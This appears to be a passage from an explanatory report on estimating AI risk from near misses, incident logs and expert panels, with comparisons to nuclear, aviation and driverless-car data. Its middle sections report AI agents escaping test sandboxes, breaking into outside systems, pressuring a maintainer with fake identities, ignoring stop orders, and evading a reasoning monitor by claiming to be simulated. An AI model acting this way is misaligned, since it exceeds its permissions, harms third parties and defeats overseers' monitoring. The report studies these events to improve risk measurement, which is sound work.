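Trends are also hard to interpret. By Sattison's figures, the estimated frequency of core damage fell 14-fold between 1969–79 and 1980–81, while the number of precursors rose from about 15 a year to 29. Reactors became safer after Three Mile Island, but the programme has repeatedly changed its selection rules and models, and Sattison concludes that its reports should not be used to determine overall trends in risk.

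Minogue called ranking events the programme's most reliable use, and Basin and colleagues also found the ranking reasonable. Precursors can also reveal accidents that the models omit. In 1978 the Rancho Seco plant lost part of its instrumentation in what Minogue called the "light bulb incident", and the reactor then cooled too quickly. Minogue thought this arguably represented a class of accident that earlier risk studies had not covered.

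### Accident triangles

A much simpler method multiplies the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich proposed that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, and safety managers have drawn this as a triangle ever since. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) explains that researchers have struggled to replicate his ratio, partly because they have no access to his data. It is unclear whether the data came from one company or a whole industry. In records of hospital emergency visits, medication errors and British road accidents, the ratio of minor to severe outcomes varies widely.

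A fixed ratio fails because near misses differ in how dangerous they are. Here is an invented factory with 300 of them a year:

| Near miss | Number per year | Chance of a death | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip on a wet floor | 290 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 |
| Gas leak near workers | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

If the factory halves its slips, its near misses fall by 48% but its expected deaths fall by only about 1%. Under the triangle, deaths would fall by almost half. The precursor method avoids this mistake by giving each type of event its own probability.

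Near misses may still help to predict deaths. ISHN's *The safety triangle*, an interview about a study of injury data, treats whether the ratio is valid and whether near misses and minor injuries affect the number of later deaths as separate questions. A site with many near misses could well be badly managed and so more likely to have a fatal accident. That would justify inspecting the site first, but not multiplying its near misses by 1/300.

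### What aviation reports can measure

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report close calls in confidence. NASA warns users against treating report counts as rates. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports are not a random sample of incidents, and the number of reports about a problem is only a minimum for how often it occurs.

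Pilots also have more incentive to report some events than others, because filing a report can protect them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has more to gain from reporting than one who notices a confusing runway sign. The reports are still very useful for finding the confusing sign, since one good description may be enough to get it replaced.

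### AI near misses on social media

The closest AI equivalent is the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It looks for cases of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers do not want. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, so that most would include a transcript of what the system had done.

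| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The team told the first model to include anything doubtful and the second to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A score of 5 requires clear evidence that is better explained by scheming-related behaviour than by a mundane cause. "Scheming-related" is a loose category, since either open disobedience or concealment is enough to qualify. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

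Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, so raising the cut-off to 6 would leave 182. On 52 test posts, the stronger model agreed with the human reviewers slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the team had chosen the test posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas nearly all of the 183,420 posts were irrelevant. If the model wrongly accepted one post in 1,000, it would produce about 183 false reports, a fifth of the 895.

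The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. This is decent evidence that the rise was not just due to more people talking about the subject. But several companies released more capable agents during these months, and people may have used agents more. If use tripled, that would account for nearly all of the remaining increase. Users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

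The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. The study had already counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the count roughly halved by June and then doubled again. Such swings are quite normal in social media activity but would be strange in an underlying risk. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 1,600 and that software developers had posted most of the cases. AIM, the OECD's news monitor, classifies the coverage of all 300 July incidents as one incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

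None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions X users ran or what share of users would post about a misbehaving agent. Developers who work under confidentiality rules cannot share their transcripts. Users would not notice a successful deception, so it is unlikely to appear. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that estimating a tendency to scheme would require knowing the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not.

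The collection also mixes near misses with actual harm. One coding agent deleted a company's live systems along with two and a half years of student submissions. The team could not tell whether such cases involved scheming or a misunderstood instruction. The distinction matters little to a user who has lost the data, but an analyst would need it because a model that hides its aims could cause very different accidents from one that misunderstands instructions.

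### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and AISI disclosed more serious events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) summarises them:

- **OpenAI:** In July, the AI platform Hugging Face found an autonomous agent in its systems. OpenAI's models had left an isolated test environment and carried out about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.
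- **Anthropic:** The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the open internet. In three incidents, they gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.
- **AISI:** The institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its own security tests, where it had allowed internet access. One agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused.

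Wheatley (2026) writes in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, along with a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

Anthropic's disclosure is unusual because it includes a denominator: six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the models could reach the internet only because somebody had misconfigured the test environment. If just 1,000 of the runs had this fault, the rate would be six in 1,000 among those runs and zero among the rest. The six runs also came from only three incidents, so they are not all independent. The one-in-23,500 figure describes one company's tests in one period and can't be used as a frequency for agents working in other companies.

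These events prove that agents can get past a test's boundaries and act on other organisations' systems without being asked, so a risk assessment that treats this as impossible is now wrong. To derive a rate of catastrophes from the events, an analyst would still have to estimate how likely each one was to escalate.

### What an escalation probability would require

A nuclear analyst can score a broken generator because engineers broadly agree on how a reactor core gets damaged. Sattison lists a mature risk model among the conditions for a precursor programme. There is no accepted accident model for loss of control over AI, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Smith and colleagues, 2025) borrows an engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control but does not itself produce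 probabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead sorts scenarios by how many people they would harm, how badly, and how hard the harm would be to interrupt. The Institute for Security and Technology rates the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, but this rating does not give the chance that a Level 2 incident becomes a Level 5 one.

Without such a model, counting more near misses adds little. Suppose companies record 10,000 AI precursors in a year and none leads to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the probability that a precursor escalates is then below 3 in 10,000. Multiplying this by 10,000 precursors a year gives an upper limit of three catastrophes a year, the same limit we would get from one year without a catastrophe and no count of precursors. The nuclear programme does better because its models use separate evidence, such as how often generators fail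 in tests.

An analyst also has to know what stopped each event. Suppose agents try to delete a live database 100 times a year and have failed every time so far. If a permission system stopped them and it works 999 times in 1,000, we should expect one deletion every ten years. If they failed because they mistyped a command, and they do that half the time, we should expect 50 deletions a year and have been extremely lucky to see none.

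In the AISI case, the last barrier was a human maintainer, but nobody knows what share of maintainers would have accepted the code. The OpenAI case is more worrying because a more persistent model got past an obstacle that had seemed reliable. OpenAI said that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, so an analyst who had recorded those attempts might have trusted it. The probability that a barrier stops an AI agent can change with the next release, while a backup generator's failure rate changes slowly.

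Finally, estimating from near misses requires full logs. NRC analysts can date a generator fault from its last successful test. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old test runs, and the earliest dated from April. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, none of the summer's incidents had real-time monitoring, and the disclosures varied in detail. The institute also wants to know what the test prompts said and whether other organisations were affected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. If so, the precursor count is also too low, by an unknown amount.

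The method could already work for narrower accidents, such as an agent permanently destroying a customer's data. A company could count how often its agents try to delete the wrong data, how often permissions allow it, and how often no usable backup exists. With invented figures of 20 attempts per million tasks, 10% and 5%, the result is:

20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1 permanent losses per million tasks

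Companies already keep some of these counts in their routine monitoring, and they could measure the last one by testing their backups. But they would have to check that the steps are independent. An agent with permission to delete the data may also have permission to delete the backup, in which case the 5% would be far too low.

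## Event rates from driverless-car fleets and AI companies' own logs

Few companies publish counts of their agents' mistakes together with the number of tasks attempted. Comparable data is easier to find for driverless cars, because American operators must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and some fleets' mileage is public. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, combines its crash and mileage data on its website. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

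| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 156 | 863 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 66 | 371 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 3 | 50 |

The last two columns follow from the percentage reductions that Waymo publishes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) concludes that the cars are much safer than human drivers. The evidence for this is strong for injury crashes on these streets. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three serious crashes is 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't explain the gap between 3 and 50.

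Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check the crash count because NHTSA publishes the crash reports and Waymo lists which ones it counted. The mileage comes from the company, as it did for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. California requires operators to report mileage, so Abraham and colleagues could use the state's records to test AIID.

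### The human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark divides crashes in police records by the miles that people drove in the same areas. It covers only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, so a national average would make a fleet look better or worse depending on which city it served.

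People don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo corrects the human rate upwards:

corrected rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

The corrected rate of 3.91 therefore corresponds to about 2.66 reported crashes per million miles. The 32% is a national estimate based on police and insurance data and a telephone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. But even without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 73%, instead of 82%.

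Waymo made no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries. If police records miss some of those, the comparison slightly understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo's own count of serious crashes may also be too low, because the company relies on a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and labels the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count and lower the reduction from 94% to 88%.

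Minor collisions are much harder to compare. Driverless-car companies must report any contact that allegedly caused damage, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a minor collision. NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 60% of damage-only crashes.

The benchmark also averages over all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. It can help show whether replacing some of today's driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but not whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because public mileage figures are yearly averages. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, so the comparison is biased if Waymo's share of night driving differs from the average driver's.

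### How far the crash rate transfers

The 82% reduction is an average over very different types of crash. At the benchmark rate, Waymo would have had 340 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but it had 13. For front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the reduction was only from 139 to 73. The count ignores fault, so it includes crashes in which another driver hit the back of a Waymo. In a place where most injuries come from front-to-rear collisions, the overall reduction would probably be smaller. An insurer who applied the city figure to motorways would be using a rate from different conditions, as a refinery does when it uses North Sea leak rates.

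The rate has also fallen. A worked example on Waymo's website uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The latest total implies about 32 more in the following 149.5 million miles, or 0.21 per million. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, but Waymo may have changed which crashes it counts, and it now drives in more places. If the drop is real, the published rate of 0.30 per million is too low for the early miles and too high for the recent ones.

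### Why deaths are harder to measure

Waymo gives no separate rate for deaths. If human drivers would have one fatal crash per 100 million miles on the same streets, roughly the national rate, they would have about 2.2 in 220.6 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 11% chance of having none over that distance. By the rule of three, the fleet would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was safer. With one fatal crash, it would need about 470 million.

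Smaller improvements take far longer to confirm. If driverless cars had 20% fewer crashes than human drivers, about 17 million miles of driving would give an even chance of detecting the difference in injury crashes. The same chance for fatal crashes would take about 7 billion miles, which is 36 times what all American driverless cars drove in 2025, and the software would change many times before the cars had driven that far.

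The accident triangle's assumption that deaths fall in proportion to injuries may not hold for driverless cars, because the crashes they avoid may be more or less deadly than the ones they still have. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is better evidence about deaths than its rate of minor injuries, because serious crashes are closer in severity to fatal ones.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users

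AI companies also have data on both events and exposure for their chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues based their national estimate on this figure. ChatGPT had 850 million weekly users by December, so the same rate would mean about 1.3 million people a week.

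OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and the company then measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It called the result an initial analysis and did not publish the sample size, the error rates of its detection system or a margin of error.

OpenAI published similar figures for other kinds of distress, including possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users. Some of these users are also counted in the 0.15% for suicidal planning, so the two figures can't be added together. OpenAI also found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, but that figure includes implicit signs, whereas the user figure for suicidal planning counts only explicit ones.

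The company says that events this rare are difficult to measure and that small differences in method can significantly change the figures. It warns that its estimates may "change materially" and that later measurements may not be comparable with these. An apparent trend between two such estimates could therefore come entirely from a new definition.

The rate of bad replies in ordinary use is more relevant to measuring harm than exposure is. OpenAI estimates that this rate fell by 65% for conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it didn't publish the rate before or after, and neither can be calculated from its tests on challenging conversations. Clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a failure rate of a few per cent depends heavily on who grades the replies.

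### When most flags are wrong

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies use classifiers, programs that sort them automatically. A classifier has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.15% of users are really at risk, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These error rates are invented and are not OpenAI's. For every million users:

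| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share, and only about 12% of the flags are correct. Harmless cases are so common that 1% of them far outnumber all the real ones. OpenAI compares this to medical tests for rare diseases and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

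If an analyst knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, the correct answer. But the calculation subtracts an expected false-alarm share of 1% from a flagged share of 1.13%, so a tiny error in the specificity greatly changes the result. In the next table, the analyst always assumes a specificity of 99%.

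| Actual specificity | Share flagged | Corrected estimate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1.23% | 0.26% | 0.15% |
| 99.0% | 1.13% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 99.1% | 1.03% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
| 99.2% | 0.93% | −0.07% | 0.15% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point moves the estimate by about 75%, and an error twice as large makes it negative. Sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be only 11% too low.

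To get the estimate to within about 10%, the company would have to measure the specificity by checking the classifier on roughly 1.7 million conversations known to be harmless. The people labelling them would also have to be right almost every time, because mislabelling one conversation in 1,000 would be as damaging as the errors in the table.

It takes less work to have people review a sample of the flags. With 1.13% of users flagged, if reviewers read 1,000 flags and confirm 119, the estimated share of users who are both flagged and at risk is 1.13% × 11.9%, or about 0.135%, with a margin of error of 0.023 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on an assumed specificity, but it leaves out at-risk users the classifier missed. They make up about one in 6,600 unflagged users, so reviewing 10,000 unflagged users at random would find only one or two.

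Raw flag counts can also hide a real improvement. If the share of users at risk fell by half, the share flagged would fall only from 1.13% to 1.07%, a 6% drop that observers might dismiss as noise.

Better classifiers reduce these problems. If OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users its system flagged, the specificity must have been at least 99.85%, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. Even that specificity would be compatible with a true share far below 0.15%.

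### Rates from 2026

Companies have since released figures on other harmful conversations and on misbehaving agents. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* describes a study of ordinary use. SecurityBrief New Zealand covers OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. Anthropic searched its records for cases like the break-ins it had disclosed in July. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns security tests by the AI Security Institute.

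| Data | Events | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations | Severe "reality distortion" in about 1 in 1,300 | 1.5 million conversations |
| Claude conversations | "Action distortion" in about 1 in 6,000 | 1.5 million conversations |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | About 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, none of the highest | Tens of millions of agent runs over five months |
| Anthropic's tests, training runs and other records | Four incidents involving seven runs | 481 million transcripts |
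| AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 | Nine runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs |

In the conversation study, reality distortion means Claude gave false information that the user believed, and action distortion means it wrote out a decision, such as a message to send, that the user followed word for word. The rates correspond to about 1,150 conversations with reality distortion and 250 with action distortion, so the error from chance is roughly 6% and 12%. Classification errors could matter much more. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,300 would produce the reality distortion figure even if there were no real cases.

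OpenAI's agents triggered no alerts at the highest severity, which the company reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If there were 30 million runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one such alert in ten million runs. But that limit applies only to behaviour the monitor recognises and to use by OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ from customers'. The 1,000 moderate alerts would be one in 30,000 runs, but many came from staff deliberately provoking the agents.

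OpenAI ran one useful check on the monitor's sensitivity and found that it had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. Employees also report mainly what they notice, so the check gives little evidence of whether the monitor catches misbehaviour that an agent hides.

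Anthropic's search shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The review behind its figure of one run in 23,500 missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Although the models had not become any safer, the rate was now seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, which is roughly 2,900 times lower than the first rate.

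Neither rate measures incidents per opportunity, because neither total shows how many runs had the configuration error that left internet access open. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises from one outside partner.

The AISI tests come closer to providing a rate per opportunity. With internet access allowed, the model took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs (95% interval roughly 10% to 36%). But all the runs used one type of exercise, without the safeguards used on released models. The 21% could serve as a conditional probability for that situation, but a risk assessment would also need an estimate of how often similar situations arise in ordinary use.

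Anthropic also built simulated versions of its own incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The improvement may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Some company figures have no denominator. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 but doesn't give the number of accounts in use. People can also lose an account for reasons other than harm, such as living in an unsupported country. In the same period, users made 398,000 appeals and Anthropic upheld 42,000, or about 11%. The share of all bans that were wrong is probably lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

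### What the logs miss

A chat log ends when the user stops typing, so if someone follows bad medical advice and falls ill a week later, the company may never find out. Counting alarming conversations could also overstate harm, because some may lead to none. Waymo's cars record a collision as it happens, and a police officer often records the injuries. To get the same information about chatbots, researchers would have to link conversations to medical records, which raises serious privacy problems.

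Like the misuse reports, company logs leave out open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Some conversations on the company's own systems also go unchecked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors talk to models and rate them. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags. Counting only flags would therefore have given a misleading rate of zero across 133 million exchanges.

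Anthropic's monitoring of agents inside the company also missed some use, and only about 50 agent runs a week went to human reviewers, according to a commentary by ai.rud.is (2026) on the company's August risk report. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was extending monitoring to most other internal use. A later rise in recorded incidents could therefore come from the wider monitoring.

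Finally, a monitor may fail to flag behaviour it has reviewed. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the July incidents. They would have missed the worst one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor classed the incident as harming nobody on that basis. A classifier's measured sensitivity therefore applies only to cases like those in its test set, and it could fall if a model's reasoning becomes more persuasive, even if the monitor stays the same.

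### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts against a public federal record, but they usually can't inspect an AI company's conversation logs. Publishing the logs would violate users' privacy, and companies also want to protect their methods. Any outside check would therefore have to come from independent evaluators to whom the companies give access.

The evaluation group METR has done the most work of this kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of the agents those companies use internally. It also stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Such tests can reveal cases that monitoring missed and that are therefore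 absent from a company's count of alerts.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they did not go through the underlying logs. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review is useful evidence about the company's reasoning, but it doesn't verify any event rate.

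Giving outside assessors more access doesn't always help readers. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, although that is better than having only the company's word.

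Outside access to AI companies' internal systems is improving. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. An evaluator with that access could draw a random sample of unflagged conversations and measure what the classifiers miss. The evaluator would still need the company's permission, whereas NHTSA can investigate an operator whose crash reports look inconsistent.

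In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had declined to give them information they requested about its July disclosures. They also pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth incident went undetected for even longer, from January to August, and Anthropic found it only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

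## Using expert judgement where AI counts are missing

When neither public records nor company logs supply an event rate, analysts can ask experts to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this on the grounds that AI incident reports are too scarce for robust statistics. Regulators have also begun to ask for such estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although there is no agreement on what that is.

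### How structured elicitation works

The unexplained division by ten behind the Dutch vessel frequency was an expert judgement too. Structured elicitation tries to make such judgements in a way that other people can examine. Many versions descend from the Delphi method, whose core principles, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A variant called IDEA works like this:

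1. The organiser defines a quantity precisely. "How dangerous is AI-assisted ransomware?" is too vague, but "How many attacks will one such group attempt in a year?" has a numerical answer.
2. Each expert answers alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
3. The experts compare answers and discuss their reasons. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and they don't have to agree.
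4. Everyone answers again alone, and the organiser combines the second answers.

Some organisers also ask calibration questions, whose answers they already know. If an expert claims to be 80% confident in each range, about 80% of the ranges should contain the right answer, but most people's ranges are too narrow.

The organiser can weight each expert's estimate by their score. Suppose one expert expects 2 attacks a year and another expects 20, which gives a simple average of 11. If the first expert's ranges contained the correct answer to eight of ten test questions and the second's to only four, a crude two-to-one weighting gives 8. This method favours experts who know the limits of their knowledge, but an expert who knows those limits for past crimes may not know them for future AI.

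### What SaferAI's experts disagreed about

The research organisation SaferAI has published some of the most detailed AI risk models of this kind. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which security experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI model's help. The experts assumed that the model could solve hacking puzzles up to a given difficulty. They worked in two groups with the same materials, and both groups started from a 25% chance of success without AI. The table shows the five published answers for the fourth of five puzzles.

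| | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 40–60% | 32–35% | 18 points |
| After discussion | 55–60% | 33% | 25 points |

Discussion increased agreement within each group but widened the gap between the groups. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than puzzles. Five people are too few to settle which group was right, but someone who saw only one group could have mistaken its members' agreement for knowledge.

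The larger study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. That model has ten factors because the chance of success is split into steps. Each factor needed an estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave up to 50 estimates per round.

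The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some thought AI would bring in new criminals. Others replied that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical, citing a gang that had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure three times lower than it.

SaferAI also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five security experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so halving three factors reduces the total to one-eighth. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's. The other eight risk models rely on simulated experts alone for the effect of AI. Their totals could be far too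 low, or the human panel's could be far too high.

The result also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. They weighted the nine people equally and kept each person's estimates together. If eight experts' answers each implied damage of $10 million a year and the ninth's implied $1 billion, the average would be $120 million, 12 times what most of the panel expected. In the real results, too, the average was above the range that held the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

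Even the width of an expert's range matters. For quantities, the model fits a curve with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

With a most likely value of 10 attacks and limits of 1 and 200, the mean is 40. Lowering the upper limit to 20 cuts the mean to 10, even though the most likely value stays the same. This helps explain the unexpected result that 2025's best AI appeared to reduce the risk from state espionage and from ransomware at large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

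Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model assumes that criminals have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. The model is more useful for identifying what the answer depends on, and the number of attackers is among the most important factors.

### Larger panels

Expert estimates measure belief rather than frequency, however many experts are surveyed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. For "dangerous capabilities" the average was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It would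 narrow as more experts were added, even if they all shared the same mistake.

The definition of a catastrophe was also broad. It covered both events causing more than a million deaths and losses of over $100 billion, which are surely much more likely. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

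Simulated panels can agree even more closely. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the models' estimates averaged 10.2%, while answers to the same question from 1,321 AI researchers varied five times as much. The models learned from much of the same writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

### When to give no estimate

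Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers, and a conclusion is only as trustworthy as its weakest input.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Official crash reports for driverless cars |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | Their estimate of bad chatbot replies about self-harm |
| 3 | Expert elicitation | A panel's range for the number of ransomware attackers |
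| 4 | Abstention | Experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree |

This is a sensible default, but the second tier isn't always more trustworthy than the third. A careful expert panel may well be better than a convenient proxy, such as the popularity of deepfake software.

Abstaining is reasonable when the purpose is to classify trends, but it is less helpful to someone who must still make a decision. A regulator who approves a product because nobody can estimate its risk has in effect assumed that the risk is low. The experts' range may be enough for a decision even when it is too wide to serve as an estimate.

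Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent half of all incidents, which cost $10 million each. It pays for itself if there would otherwise be more than 0.2 incidents a year. If experts' estimates range from 1 to 500 a year, analysts following the rule would abstain, even though the safeguard is worth buying at every value in the range. If the estimates range from 0.01 to 5, the safeguard may or may not be worth buying, and the regulator might pay for better data or require the safeguard temporarily. Analysts who abstain should therefore still publish the range.

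### How a guess comes to look like a measurement

Suppose a database lists 50 incidents in two years among 10,000 AI systems:

50 ÷ (10,000 × 2) = 0.0025, or 0.25% per system per year

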